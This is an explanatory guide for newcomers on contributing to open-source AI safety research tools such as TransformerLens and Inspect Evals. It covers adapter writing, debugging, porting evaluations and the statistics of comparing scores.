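# Contributing to shared AI safety research tools as a first project for newcomers

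## What are the shared tools of AI safety research, and how does someone contribute to them?

AI safety research studies how AI systems could cause serious harm and how people can prevent it. Much of the work is experimental. To study what happens inside a language model as it answers a question, or to compare twenty models on the same test, researchers need code that loads the models, runs them and records what they do. Research groups used to write much of this code separately. Shared tools are open-source software that many groups use, so each group doesn't have to write its own.

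The software is open source, so anyone can read the code and propose changes. That makes contributing a possible way in for newcomers to safety research, whatever their engineering experience. BlueDot, which teaches courses on AI safety, advises software engineers to start by resolving open requests in tools such as TransformerLens and Inspect. Somebody has already asked for this work, and there is usually a way to tell when it is finished, neither of which is common in a beginner's research.

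### Looking inside models, testing them and training them

A language model passes text through a long series of calculations to predict what comes next. Training sets the model's weights, which are the fixed numbers in those calculations. The model's activations are the intermediate results it computes for a particular text. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out from the weights and activations which algorithms a model has learned. In the *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide*, Neel Nanda describes the field's core operation as loading a model, looking at these numbers and editing them.

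For example, a researcher might run a model on the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and on a similar prompt about the Colosseum, storing the model's activations each time. The researcher then reruns the first prompt, replacing one component's output with its output from the second run. If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, that component probably carries information about the landmark's location.

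The TransformerLens library lets researchers write such experiments with little code. According to its README, by June 2026 it could load more than 9,000 open models from over 50 architecture families (groups of models that share an internal design). NNsight, another interpretability library, gives researchers remote access to the insides of models that are too large for their own machines. SAELens, a third, is for work with sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to break a model's activations into simpler pieces that a person may be able to interpret.

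Nanda wrote TransformerLens in 2022, after leaving the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic had an internal tool for studying the internals of models, but Nanda found very little like it outside the company, though there was plenty of software for using and training models. Bryce Meyer took over as primary maintainer (the person who decides what enters a project's code and keeps it working) in April 2024, according to Meyer's *TransformerLens 2.0*, and Jonah Larson succeeded Meyer in February 2026. Both came from commercial software engineering. Larson first contributed in autumn 2025, only a few months before becoming primary maintainer, according to *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026). This path is hardly typical, since Larson had a decade of professional experience and had worked with Meyer before, but it does show how few people there are between a contributor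 and responsibility for a tool that a whole field uses.

Evaluation software tests models from the outside. An evaluation consists of a set of tasks, a way to run a model on them, and a way to score the results. In the documentation for *Inspect*, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for writing and running evaluations, these parts are called the dataset, solver, and scorer. For SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the dataset pairs each question with its correct answer, the solver sends the question to the model and collects the reply, and the scorer has a model judge whether the reply matches the answer. This takes about twenty lines of Python. Harder tests have the same structure. In a "capture the flag" exercise, the solver lets the model run commands over many turns on an isolated computer, and the scorer looks for a hidden piece of text in the model's final answer.

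JJ Allaire, who had earlier worked on the programming tool RStudio, created Inspect at the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Allaire wrote in *Case Study* (2024) that its purpose was collaboration on safety testing, particularly in the public sector. When the institute released Inspect publicly on 10 May 2024, its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that collaboration on testing required a shared and accessible approach (UK government, *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform*, 2024). As of November 2026, the institute, now called the AI Security Institute, develops Inspect with Meridian Labs, which Allaire founded.

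Inspect Evals, which is easy to confuse with the Inspect framework, is a separate collection of tests that people have written for Inspect. The collection had more than 200 tests by June 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. The tests range from school mathematics to whether a model will contradict its own beliefs when someone pressures it to lie. The framework's maintainers handle problems such as Inspect failing to connect to a company's model, while the collection's maintainers handle errors in the tests, such as a wrong answer key.

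The institute started the collection with Arcadia Impact, a non-profit, and the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre. Allaire explained in *Announcing Inspect Evals* in November 2024 that organisations had been implementing the same benchmarks privately, which duplicated work and left the code without outside review. Arcadia Impact has managed the collection under contract since January 2025. Jay Bailey, one of the maintainers, confirmed this in spring 2026 but added that a restructuring was under way.

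Training infrastructure is the code that researchers use to change a model's weights, for example to test whether a new training method makes a model more honest. A small experiment may fit on one graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that does most AI computation, but larger ones require dividing the model or the data among many chips and keeping them all in use. BlueDot's examples of useful engineering include adapting a single-GPU experiment to run on many machines, and raising the share of a processor's capacity being used from 30% to 90% by handling data and memory better. An engineer can do a lot of this work without designing the experiment, but they need to ask the researchers what the experiment is for.

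### From issue to merge

Most of these projects keep their code on GitHub, a website where people store software and discuss changes to it. The steps from a reported problem to a finished change are much the same in each project, and an invented bug in Inspect Evals can illustrate them.

HellaSwag is a test in which a model reads the start of a scene and picks the most plausible of four endings. The dataset stores the correct ending as a number that starts from zero, and the evaluation code converts 0 to A, 1 to B and so on. If a new version of the dataset started counting from one, the code would record B wherever the right answer was A, and a model that picked every correct ending would score close to zero. Random guessing would score about 25%, so a user who saw a strong model score below that would have good reason to suspect the code.

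A user or contributor first opens an issue, which is a public entry describing a bug or a wanted change. On many projects, maintainers add the label "good first issue" to those they think suit first-time contributors. As of May 2026, Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* requires contributors to assign the issue to themselves before they start. The contributor then downloads a copy of the code and works on that, so nothing they break affects anyone else.

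The fix might be one line, and most of the effort goes into showing that it works. The contributor writes a unit test, a few lines of code that check that a record with a known answer produces the right letter. The test should fail on the old code and pass on the new. They then run the evaluation on about ten questions with a cheap model and read the output. Because the fix changes scores, they also raise the evaluation's version number so that nobody unknowingly compares results from before and after. The command "make check" looks for formatting mistakes and some kinds of programming error.

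Next the contributor opens a pull request, a proposed change that shows maintainers which lines changed. At Inspect Evals, an AI system comments first and a human reviewer follows, usually within a couple of days. Reviewers may correct small things themselves, but the contributor must address any real problem they raise. Once satisfied, a maintainer merges the pull request, and the fix becomes part of the code that everyone downloads.

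As of September 2026, TransformerLens' *AGENTS.md* directs nearly all pull requests to a development branch, a working copy of the code that maintainers periodically release to the public. GitHub's servers then run the tests on three versions of Python and check the formatting and the documentation examples. The project separates unit tests, which examine one piece of code in isolation, from integration tests, which examine how several pieces work together. Meyer explains that this separation narrows the search for a fault, because if the unit tests pass and the integration tests fail, the fault probably lies in a connection between pieces.

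None of this requires expensive hardware. TransformerLens' tests run on GitHub's free machines, which have no GPUs, so its *Contributing* (May 2026) asks that tests use very small models, some with a single layer. Similarly, SAELens contributors run the full set of automatic checks on their own computers and open a pull request if everything passes.

Larger contributions need more steps before the code. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025), a paper on how Inspect Evals worked at the time, describes five-week groups in which each volunteer ported an evaluation, or re-implemented a published test in Inspect so that it gave the same results. A project manager and a fellow volunteer reviewed each volunteer's plan before the volunteer wrote a draft pull request. By May 2026 the maintainers had stopped accepting code for new evaluations, though they still welcomed fixes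 and updates to existing ones.

### What makes a task well specified

The HellaSwag bug suits a newcomer because it is a well-specified task, meaning one with four properties. It has a stated end result, which is that every record should carry the letter of its correct ending. Its scope is bounded, since the fault lies in one conversion in one evaluation. It has a reference result, a published or original output to check the new code against, which here is the dataset's own answer key. Finally, the contributor can run the check without asking an expert whether the answer looks right.

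Someone who adds a family of models to TransformerLens also has a reference to check against, because the outputs must match those of the original implementation. The maintainers of Inspect Evals favour evaluations with a clear scope and a method that others can replicate. They also expect published results for at least one leading model, so that they can compare a new implementation with the original. One contributor quoted in Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals* (2025), an appeal for funds, enjoyed the work partly because each benchmark had a clear scope. Arcadia Impact collected that statement to support the appeal, so it is weak evidence of how contributors feel in general, but it fits the way the tasks are designed.

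An open research question is quite different. One project Nanda suggests to beginners is to take a toy language model with one to four layers, find something interesting that it does, and work out how. Nobody can state the end result in advance, because the researcher has yet to find the behaviour. The scope can grow without limit, since explaining one part of the model raises questions about the parts that feed into it. The researcher has no earlier answer to compare with and no command to run that checks whether an explanation is true. Nanda's advice on this project is "Don't expect to really finish anything". On a related kind of project that uses even simpler models, Nanda warns that it is easy to find something striking that has no bearing on real models.

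Many projects fall between these extremes. Nanda also suggests training a small model on an invented algorithmic problem and then working out how the model solves it. The researcher knows what the model is supposed to compute, which is a partial reference result, but has nothing to check the learned method against. Nanda thinks such projects are the most likely to reach a satisfying conclusion.

The four properties explain why a newcomer can finish a task, but not whether the task helps the field, which is a question to ask about any such contribution. In *Fit testing AI benchmarking*, a former iOS engineer describes adding a test of moral reasoning to Inspect Evals in early 2026, with the help of a coding agent (an AI system that writes and tests code over many steps). The project took three weeks, and maintainers accepted the result. The engineer was still unsure of its value, having met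 safety researchers who believed that most evaluations advance AI capabilities more than safety. Bailey, who had reviewed the code, replied that these critics had a point about at least some kinds of test.

The other is what the project teaches. The engineer was surprised by how familiar the work felt, since it involved building tools, writing code to a specification and making sure tests covered it. That was encouraging for someone looking for a job that matched their skills. It is less clear that the project gave them practice in research judgment, which is skill in choosing questions, designing tests, doubting results and deciding when to stop or change direction.

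## What does a well-specified task in an interpretability library look like?

When a company releases a new family of open language models, researchers can't study it in TransformerLens until somebody writes an architecture adapter, the code that maps the parts of those models to the library's standard names. Writing an adapter is one of the larger jobs open to newcomers there, and they can check their work against the same model running in Hugging Face's software, which most people use to run open models. The adapter is correct if the model gives the same outputs in TransformerLens as in Hugging Face's code and every internal value has the right name.

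TransformerLens has a list of adapters that still need to be written. According to its *HuggingFace Model Scraper*, a program searches Hugging Face for model architectures that have no adapter and records each one with a relevance score.

### Activations and hooks

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention component, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream. After the last block, the model turns the total into logits, which are scores for each token that could come next.

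The weights of such a model are stored in a file, so anyone can read them. The activations are harder to access, because ordinary code discards each one after using it. TransformerLens solves this with hooks, which are points in the calculation where the library passes the current value to a function that the researcher has written. The function can save the value or replace it, and the model continues with whatever the function returns. According to a comment in TransformerLens' *HookedTransformer.py* (2026), the library puts a hook on every notable activation.

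In the Eiffel Tower experiment, a researcher would use a hook to save one component's output on the Colosseum prompt, then use the same hook to insert that output into the run on the Eiffel Tower prompt.

TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists each hook's name and expected shape. For example, `blocks.5.mlp.hook_out` is the output of the MLP in the sixth block, because blocks are numbered from zero. In the smallest GPT-2 model, which represents each token as a list of 768 numbers, a ten-token prompt produces a 1 × 10 × 768 array at that hook. The names are the same across model families, so an experiment written for GPT-2 can often run on Llama, Meta's family of open models, with little change, but this is useful only if each name refers to the same thing in both models.

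### The change of April 2026

Before version 3.0, TransformerLens loaded models through HookedTransformer, a single general implementation of a transformer. To add a new architecture, contributors had to re-implement the model's calculation within HookedTransformer and find any differences from the original. Larson called this the biggest pain point of the first two versions. Support for new models lagged behind their release, and version 2.0 covered only about two dozen model families.

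Version 3.0, released on 17 April 2026, replaced this with TransformerBridge. The bridge wraps Hugging Face's implementation, so contributors write one adapter for each architecture instead of rebuilding the model. It covered 48 architectures at launch, and Larson was already working on a tool that would use Anthropic's Claude to draft new adapters.

The reference result also became easier to use. HookedTransformer adjusted a model's weights as it loaded them, which made analysis easier without changing the predictions, but its internal values didn't match Hugging Face's. The bridge leaves the weights alone unless a researcher turns on what the TransformerLens migration guide calls compatibility mode, so a contributor can compare its version of a model with Hugging Face's layer by layer.

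### Writing the adapter

Suppose a lab releases a family of models called Heron, the smallest of which has one billion weights. TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Creation Guide* describes how a contributor would add it to the library.

Contributors start by reading Hugging Face's code for the model and taking notes. The guide calls writing code before understanding the architecture "the single biggest time-waster". Almost every new model is a variation on an older one, so the next step is to find the closest existing adapter and list every way the new model differs. Heron is much like Llama, but it uses different names for one normalisation layer and a small constant, and it caps its logits.

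The contributor then records a few facts about the model's design, such as the kind of normalisation and how the model represents word order. Some of these come from a configuration file that Hugging Face stores with each model. The names in this file also differ from those in TransformerLens, whose *HuggingFace Model Analysis Guide* gives the equivalents. For example, the length of the list of numbers representing each token is `hidden_size` in Hugging Face's file and `d_model` in TransformerLens.

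The main part of the adapter is a map from standard names to the places where Hugging Face keeps each component. TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Specification* gives the maps for Llama and GPT-2, and part of each looks like this:

| Component | Standard name | Location in Llama | Location in GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | `embed` | `model.embed_tokens` | `transformer.wte` |
| Stack of blocks | `blocks` | `model.layers` | `transformer.h` |
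| Normalisation before attention | `ln1` | `input_layernorm` | `ln_1` |
| Attention queries | `attn.q` | `self_attn.q_proj` | part of `attn.c_attn` |
| Input layer of the MLP | `mlp.in` | `mlp.up_proj` | `mlp.c_fc` |
| Final normalisation | `ln_final` | `model.norm` | `transformer.ln_f` |
| Output layer | `unembed` | `lm_head` | `lm_head` |

For each component, the contributor chooses one of the library's wrappers and gives it the component's location. Heron's map is the same as Llama's, except that the final normalisation is at `model.final_layernorm`.

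The next part is the rules for reshaping weights. Attention uses several heads in parallel. Each head compares a query from one token with keys from other tokens, which determines how much of their values it copies. Hugging Face usually stores the query weights of all the heads in one table, while TransformerLens separates them because researchers often study one head at a time. If Heron has 16 query heads of 128 numbers each, and each token's list has 2,048 numbers, then the table is 2,048 × 2,048. The rule splits its rows into 16 groups of 128, producing a 16 × 2,048 × 128 array. TransformerLens has a helper that does this for any model with separate tables for queries, keys and values.

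The helper needs the right number of key heads. Like many recent models, Heron saves memory by having fewer key heads than query heads. It has four key heads, each shared by four query heads, so its key weight matrix is 512 × 2,048. If a contributor forgets to pass the number of key heads to the helper, the code splits the 512 rows into 16 heads of 32 rows each, instead of four heads of 128. This raises no error at first because 512 is divisible by 16. The code fails later, when it tries to combine 128-dimensional queries with 32-dimensional keys, and the error message gives little indication of the cause. The TransformerLens guide lists this as a common pitfall.

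Other mistakes in reshaping cause no shape error. GPT-2 stores queries, keys and values in one table, in that order. The CodeGen family puts values before keys. A contributor who copied GPT-2's rule for CodeGen would swap keys and values, and the code would still run because they have the same shape.

The contributor then registers the adapter by adding four entries across three files. The first makes the adapter available to the library, and the second lets the loading code find it. The third marks the architecture as supported in the project's catalogue of models. The fourth names the organisation that publishes the original models, so that the catalogue includes even those that few people have downloaded. As of September 2026 the project's rules require all four entries, but its contributing page of May 2026 and the specification mention only the first two. One of the library's automatic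 tests compares the four places, so a contributor who adds only two entries should discover the omission before a reviewer does.

Finally, the contributor writes unit tests. TransformerLens' *Architecture Unit Test Suite Guide* has one rule, which is that a test is worth keeping if a realistic bug in the adapter would make it fail and no other test would catch that bug. If a line in the adapter sets the normalisation type to "RMS", a test that the type is "RMS" is useless, because it can only fail when somebody edits that line. A useful test for CodeGen would put recognisable numbers in the combined table and check that the adapter extracts the right ones as keys.

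Most of the difficulty in this work is in reading somebody else's model code closely enough to notice the few places where it differs from the code of related models. The project's contributing page describes all of the work as "mostly bookkeeping", which is a fair description of writing the code.

### Is it a bug or a rounding error?

The project also requires an integration test that runs the same tokens through both versions of a model and compares the logits. The logits are rarely identical, because the two versions may do their arithmetic in a slightly different order, which changes the rounding. The contributor has to work out whether a small mismatch comes from rounding or from a mistake.

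According to TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence*, the largest difference between the two versions in 32-bit arithmetic is usually below 0.00005, and the maintainers treat anything from 0.0001 upwards as suspicious. To check a suspicious difference, the contributor runs both versions again in 64-bit arithmetic, which has 29 more binary digits of precision and so makes each rounding error about 540 million times smaller. A mismatch of 0.0001 caused by rounding should fall to roughly 0.000000000001. If it stays near 0.0001, there is a bug.

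A wrong constant in Heron's normalisation could easily be mistaken for rounding error. Normalisation divides a token's numbers by √(m + ε), where m is the mean of their squares and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose Hugging Face's version uses ε = 0.000001, but the adapter looks for the constant under Llama's name for it and ends up with 0.00001. If m is 1, the final normalisation is off by about 4.5 parts in a million, which changes a logit of 20 by 0.00009. A rounding error would shrink in 64-bit arithmetic, but this difference would still be 0.00009 because the constant is wrong. The project's rules of September 2026 forbid contributors to blame a mismatch on rounding without evidence of this kind.

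Contributors can locate a bug by comparing the two versions at each hook in turn, starting from the embedding. The mistake is usually at the first hook where the values differ. The debugging page recommends starting with a single token, since most adapter bugs show up even then, and lists common symptoms with their likely causes. For example, if the queries, keys and values match but the attention output doesn't, the contributor should check the number of key heads.

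### What a verified model can still hide

The last required step is a run of the project's verification tool on real, trained models. The creation guide recommends up to five of the smaller models in the family, because some bugs only appear at certain sizes. The tool works in four phases:

- Phase 1 compares the model's outputs with Hugging Face's.
- Phase 2 tests whether the hooks work.
- Phase 3 tests the optional processing of weights.
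- Phase 4 has the model generate text and scores its quality.

A model passes if its score in every phase reaches that phase's threshold. The guide doesn't give the thresholds. If a model fails, the contributor has to find the cause and run the tool again.

This step needs more hardware than the tests do. According to the documentation for TransformerLens' *verify_models module*, phase 1 holds two copies of the model in memory, the original and the wrapped one. At four bytes per weight, both copies of the one-billion-weight Heron take about 8 GB, which a good laptop has, but a model with seven billion weights needs about 56 GB. The tool skips models too large for the machine and doesn't count them as failures.

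A pass is good evidence that the adapter works, but when a threshold is below a perfect score, a model can fail some of the checks and still count as verified. Contributors and users should therefore look at the individual scores and ask what went wrong in any phase that lost points.

If a model runs out of memory, the contributor can, under the guide, retry in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that halves memory use. Differences of up to 0.01 are normal in that format, and the mistake with Heron's constant is about a hundred times smaller, so no comparison in bfloat16 could reveal it.

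If the adapter left out Heron's cap on logits, a test might or might not catch the bug, depending on the model's weights. Google's Gemma 2 has a similar cap, which replaces each logit x with 30 × tanh(x/30). This hardly changes small logits but shrinks large ones, so 20 becomes about 17.5. A comparison on a trained model would probably expose the missing cap at once. But when a model is too big for the project's test machines, the integration test uses a tiny version with random weights, which tend to give logits close to zero. The cap changes a logit of 0.5 by less than 0.00005, which looks like rounding error. Only the run on a trained model would catch the mistake, and the tool may have skipped that run for lack of memory.

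A label can also be wrong even when all the outputs are right. Llama's MLP has two layers of the same shape that read the same input, which the library calls "gate" and "in". If Hugging Face's own code is doing the calculation, an adapter that swapped the two names could still produce correct logits, but any researcher who asked for one layer's activations would get the other's. This mistake is probably worse for research than a small numerical error, because nothing would look wrong in the results. The guide recommends skimming the adapter alongside Hugging Face's code before opening a pull request, but the map is worth reading more slowly to check every name.

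Phase 4 has a different weakness, because it scores the text with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Models*, the public list of verified models, warns that the scores are for English, so a model that writes good Finnish could score badly even if its adapter is correct.

### Smaller tasks

An adapter is a lot to take on as a first contribution. Fixing a bug is usually quicker, and Ecosyste.ms' *Issues*, a site that indexes GitHub activity, lists a suitable one. In early 2025, a user reported that TransformerLens still contacted Hugging Face for a Qwen model's configuration when given a copy of the model already on their computer. The desired result is easy to state: the library should use the local copy. A contributor could check the fix by loading the model offline.

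As of September 2026, the project considers a bug fix done when the contributor has reproduced the bug in a test, fixed it, and confirmed that the test, formatting checks and type checks all pass. If the same behaviour exists in both HookedTransformer and TransformerBridge, the contributor has to change both in one pull request. Fixes to HookedTransformer, the older system, need particular care because the maintainers have set aside its end-to-end tests.

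The title of an issue or pull request is a poor guide to its size. In early 2025, Meyer, then the primary maintainer, opened a pull request called "Upgrade transformers", referring to Hugging Face's library. This can involve much more than changing a version number, because adapters depend on how that library arranges its models and, according to the project's rules, even a minor new version can break some of them. Someone who took this on might have to repair code for dozens of architectures they had never looked at.

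Updating a demo is a better-sized task. TransformerLens includes demo notebooks, which combine explanation, code and the code's results. Moving one from HookedTransformer to TransformerBridge may only require importing the new class, loading the model with it, and switching on compatibility mode. The last step is easy to forget because the notebook runs without it, but many of the internal values will then be different. A contributor can check their work with a project command that reruns the notebook and compares the results with the saved ones. They should be cautious about replacing the saved results, because the check would then pass even if the change was wrong.

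Some documentation tasks can also be checked by running code. The page that lists the hooks describes `blocks.{i}.attn.hook_out` in one place as the residual stream after attention and in another as the output of attention. These differ because the stream after attention is the stream before it plus the attention output. A contributor could run a tiny model, compare the arrays, and correct whichever description is wrong. A researcher who trusted the wrong description could credit attention with information that was already in the stream.

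### Where the specification runs out

An adapter covers an architecture, but some of a model's behaviour depends on settings that vary between models with the same architecture. The main example is the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Some models use a special marker at the start of every text, and others don't. Suppose the original Heron model uses one, but a version that another lab has trained further doesn't. With the wrong setting, the library would add an extra token to the start of the second model's prompts, and researchers would be studying its response to input unlike its training data.

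Comparing outputs with Hugging Face's can't detect this if both versions receive the same ready-made tokens. The problem usually appears in phase 4, when the model generates text. The TransformerLens debugging page advises contributors to read each model's own tokenizer settings instead of copying them from a related model. An adapter can set a default, but no single default suits both Herons, so the contributor has to decide how to handle the difference or ask a maintainer.

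Sometimes a new architecture doesn't fit the library's shared code. A 2026 TransformerLens commit note describes an adapter for Marian, a family of 154 translation models. Marian is similar to an older design called Bart, and the adapter could record most of the differences. But the library's wrapper for position embeddings expected an array of numbers as input, and Marian's code passes only an array's dimensions. The contributor had to change the wrapper, which other model families also use. After a change like that, the contributor needs to know that nothing else has broken, as well as that the adapter matches Marian's outputs.

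State-space models such as Mamba are further from the standard pattern. They have no attention heads, so a name like `attn.q` has nothing to refer to. Larson described the support for them in version 3.0 as rough and a proof of concept. Someone improving it can compare the outputs with Hugging Face's, but they also have to choose which internal values should have hooks and what to call them, and there is no reference result for those choices.

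## What does porting an evaluation involve?

Someone who ports an evaluation has to reproduce a published score. This is harder to check than an architecture adapter, whose outputs a contributor can compare with the original model's number by number. Language models often answer the same question differently between runs, so two correct versions of a test rarely give exactly the same score, and the contributor has to decide how large a difference to accept.

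Since May 2026, contributors have kept new evaluations in their own repositories, but the procedure that Inspect Evals' maintainers developed between 2024 and 2026 still applies to anyone porting a test.

### From a paper to working code

Suppose a research group publishes Stockroom, a test of 1,000 multiple-choice questions about which chemicals are safe to store together, and reports that a leading model answered 80% of them correctly. A contributor wants to port the test to Inspect.

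Newcomers start by checking that nobody else is already porting the test and by looking for existing code. The group that created the test may have published its code, and other collections of tests may include a version. Inspect Evals' *Benchmark Implementation Methodology* lets contributors adapt such code if they credit it. It also recommends porting a simple question-and-answer test like Stockroom first, before tests in which the model uses tools over many steps.

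The contributor then writes a plan. According to *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025), plans in the project's volunteer groups had to cover the scope of the test, the method, the scoring, and how the contributor would verify the result. Most of this comes from reading the evaluation's paper closely to find out which part of the dataset produced the 80%, exactly what the prompt said, whether it included worked examples, whether a reply with no answer counts as wrong, and what a model would score by guessing. Where the paper leaves something open, the contributor makes a choice and records it in a log, with the date, the reason and the likely effect on scores.

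The code has the usual dataset, solver and scorer. For Stockroom, the solver must use the paper's wording and the scorer must find the letter in each reply. Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations* advises contributors to pin the dataset, or tie the code to one fixed version of it. Pinning would have prevented the HellaSwag bug described earlier.

Some tests need a second model to judge the answers. Contributors should compare that judge's verdicts with 50 to 100 labels from people or a stronger judge, because a judge can be wrong in the same direction every time, and repeating the test won't reveal that.

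The contributor then tests the code. For Stockroom, unit tests would give the scorer awkward replies, such as one that mentions two letters or none. The project also recommends a "gold" solver, which submits the correct answer to every question without using a model. It should score 100%, and a lower score means the port is marking some right answers wrong. After that, the contributor runs about five questions with a cheap model, reads the prompts and replies, and recalculates a few scores by hand.

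They pay for a strong model only after that, then compare its score with the reference result and write a report listing every departure from the paper. As of March 2026, Inspect Evals' instructions for coding agents (*AGENTS.md*) recommended testing three models from at least two companies, using models from the original paper if possible.

### How close is close enough?

In 2025, a frontier model's score was supposed to be within 5% of the reference result. A bigger gap didn't disqualify the port, but the contributor had to investigate it, which Abbas and colleagues describe as fairly common. Contributors ran the whole dataset when they could afford to. Otherwise they used a random subset, with a maximum of $100 or 10–20% of the data.

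The 5% could mean five percentage points or 5% of the reference score, and the paper doesn't specify which. This hardly matters for Stockroom, where the range is 75–85% on the first reading and 76–84% on the second. It matters more for a hard test with a reference result of 20%, where the ranges would be 15–25% and 19–21%. The calculations below use percentage points, the more lenient reading.

Suppose the contributor tests the model on 100 of Stockroom's questions. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the score the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. For right-or-wrong answers, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of right answers and n is the number of questions. Here that is √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04, or 4 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains that the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors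 on each side of the score. That is about ±7.8 points, which is wider than the ±5-point tolerance. Even if the port were perfect and the reference result exactly right, the score would fall outside 75–85% about one time in six.

To narrow the interval to ±5 points, the contributor needs 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2/0.05² ≈ 246 questions. That exceeds the 20% cap on data for any dataset with fewer than 1,230 questions, including Stockroom.

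A faulty port can also pass if the subset is too small. The table shows both risks for a reference result of exactly 80%. The faulty port has a bug that lowers the model's true score to 72%.

| Questions | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (points) | Chance that a correct port misses 75–85% | Chance that the faulty port lands in 75–85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.9 | ±17.5 | 40% | 44% |
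| 100 | 4.0 | ±7.8 | 17% | 29% |
| 246 | 2.6 | ±5.0 | 5% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | ±2.5 | under 0.1% | 2% |

With 20 questions, the faulty port is slightly more likely to pass than the correct one is to fail, and the contributor learns almost nothing from the comparison.

By March 2026 the standard budget was much smaller. Contributors were to run the whole dataset or spend $5 per model, whichever was cheaper. At the prices the project listed for Claude Sonnet 4.5 ($3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written), a Stockroom question with 500 tokens of input and 1,000 of output would cost about 1.7 cents, so $5 would pay for around 300. An agent that read 500,000 tokens and wrote 20,000 on each task would cost $1.80 per task, so $5 would pay for two. The project considered fewer than 20 samples too few, and told contributors who could not reach that number that they could ask the maintainers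 for help with the cost. Twenty samples are enough to notice that a tool keeps crashing, but far too few to confirm a score, as the table shows.

The published result has sampling error too. If the published 80% also came from 100 questions, its standard error is 4 points. For two independent runs, the standard error of the difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), which here is √(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 points, so the 95% interval is about ±11 points. Even two perfect implementations would differ by more than 5 points about a third of the time. Each run would need around 492 questions to narrow the interval to ±5 points.

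Contributors often can't do this calculation because, as Miller points out, authors rarely publish error bars for question-and-answer tests. The project's own reports included them. The sample table in Inspect Evals' *Make an Evaluation Report* (2026) shows a model scoring 60% on 100 questions, with a standard error of 4.9 points, against a reference of 58%. The 2-point difference is well within the noise, even without counting the uncertainty in the 58%.

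The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. MGSM, a test of school mathematics, doesn't meet this assumption because its 2,500 questions are 250 problems in ten languages, and a model that solves a problem in French will probably solve it in German. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. The standard error tripled for DROP, which asks several questions about each passage. A contributor who takes a subset of such a test should draw whole groups of related questions and base the standard error on the number of groups.

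### Comparing answer by answer

A contributor can compare the original code and the port much more precisely with 100 questions by running both on the same questions with the same model. The difference on each question is 0 if the two versions agree and 1 or −1 if only one of them marks the model's answer correct. The standard error of the average difference is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of questions.

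Suppose the original code gives 80 right answers out of 100 and the port gives 78. The model got three questions right only in the port and five only in the original. The average difference is −2 points, and the standard deviation of the per-question differences, s, is about 0.28. The standard error is therefore 2.8 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −7.6 to +3.6. Treating the two runs as independent would give a standard error of 5.8 points and an interval twice as wide. Without pairing the answers by question, the contributor would need about four times as many questions to get the same precision.

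Miller recommends paired comparison for deciding which of two models is better. Pairing helps because models tend to do badly on the same questions. In Miller's idealised example, where the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, it reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third. Two versions of one test, run on the same model, should agree more closely than two different models do, so pairing will usually reduce the variance more for a port.

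Pairing also gives the contributor eight questions to read. If the port marked all five of its extra failures wrong because the reply ended with "(C)" instead of "C", the bug is obvious from reading them, but not from a 2-point gap between two averages. However, pairing requires the original's result on every question. Papers usually contain only the average, so somebody has to get the original code working and pay for a second run.

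### Running each question several times

Some of those eight disagreements may have nothing to do with the port, since the model might simply have answered differently the second time. Contributors can measure this by running each question K times and averaging the scores. The variance of the overall score is then

(Var(x) + E[σ²]/K) / n

where x is the model's long-run average score on a question, Var(x) is how much that varies between questions, and E[σ²] is the average variance between attempts at the same question. Repetition only shrinks the second term. Miller's advice is to raise K until E[σ²]/K is much smaller than Var(x), after which more runs are mostly a waste of money.

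Miller works through a test where the model's chance of answering each question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The variance between questions, Var(x), is then 1/12, and the average variance between runs of the same question, E[σ²], is 1/6. Two runs per question reduce the total variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds. With 100 such questions, the standard error is 5 points with one run each and 3.5 with four, and more runs can't bring it below 2.9. A contributor who treated the 400 answers from four runs as 400 separate questions would calculate 2.5 points, which is too low because repeated answers to one question don't show how the model handles other questions.

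To find K, Abbas and colleagues suggest running 100 random questions ten times each and calculating both terms from the results. This requires 1,000 answers before the real test begins, which is practical for short questions but not for most agent tasks.

Repeated runs help more with checking a port than this suggests, provided that both versions use the same questions. If the port is correct, the model's long-run average on each question is the same in both versions, so differences in difficulty between questions cancel out. By Miller's formulas, the standard error of the difference is then √(2E[σ²]/(Kn)), which the contributor can make as small as they like by adding runs. In the example above, it falls from 5.8 points with one run per question to 1.8 with ten. A contributor porting a test with only 100 questions can't add more questions, but they can run both versions ten times.

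### Where the specification fails

These methods all assume that the contributor can recreate the original test. Often they can't, because the paper leaves out the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, or doesn't identify the exact model version. Abbas and colleagues give this as the reason so many ports missed the target.

One of Miller's examples shows how much temperature can affect a score. On an imaginary true-or-false test, a model's chance of answering correctly varies evenly across the questions from one third to certainty, so it averages 67% at the standard temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0, the model always gives the answer it finds more likely, so it gets a question right whenever its chance was above one half. This is the case for three quarters of the questions, so it scores 75%. The change in temperature raises the score by 8 points without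 any bug, which is why Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier results.

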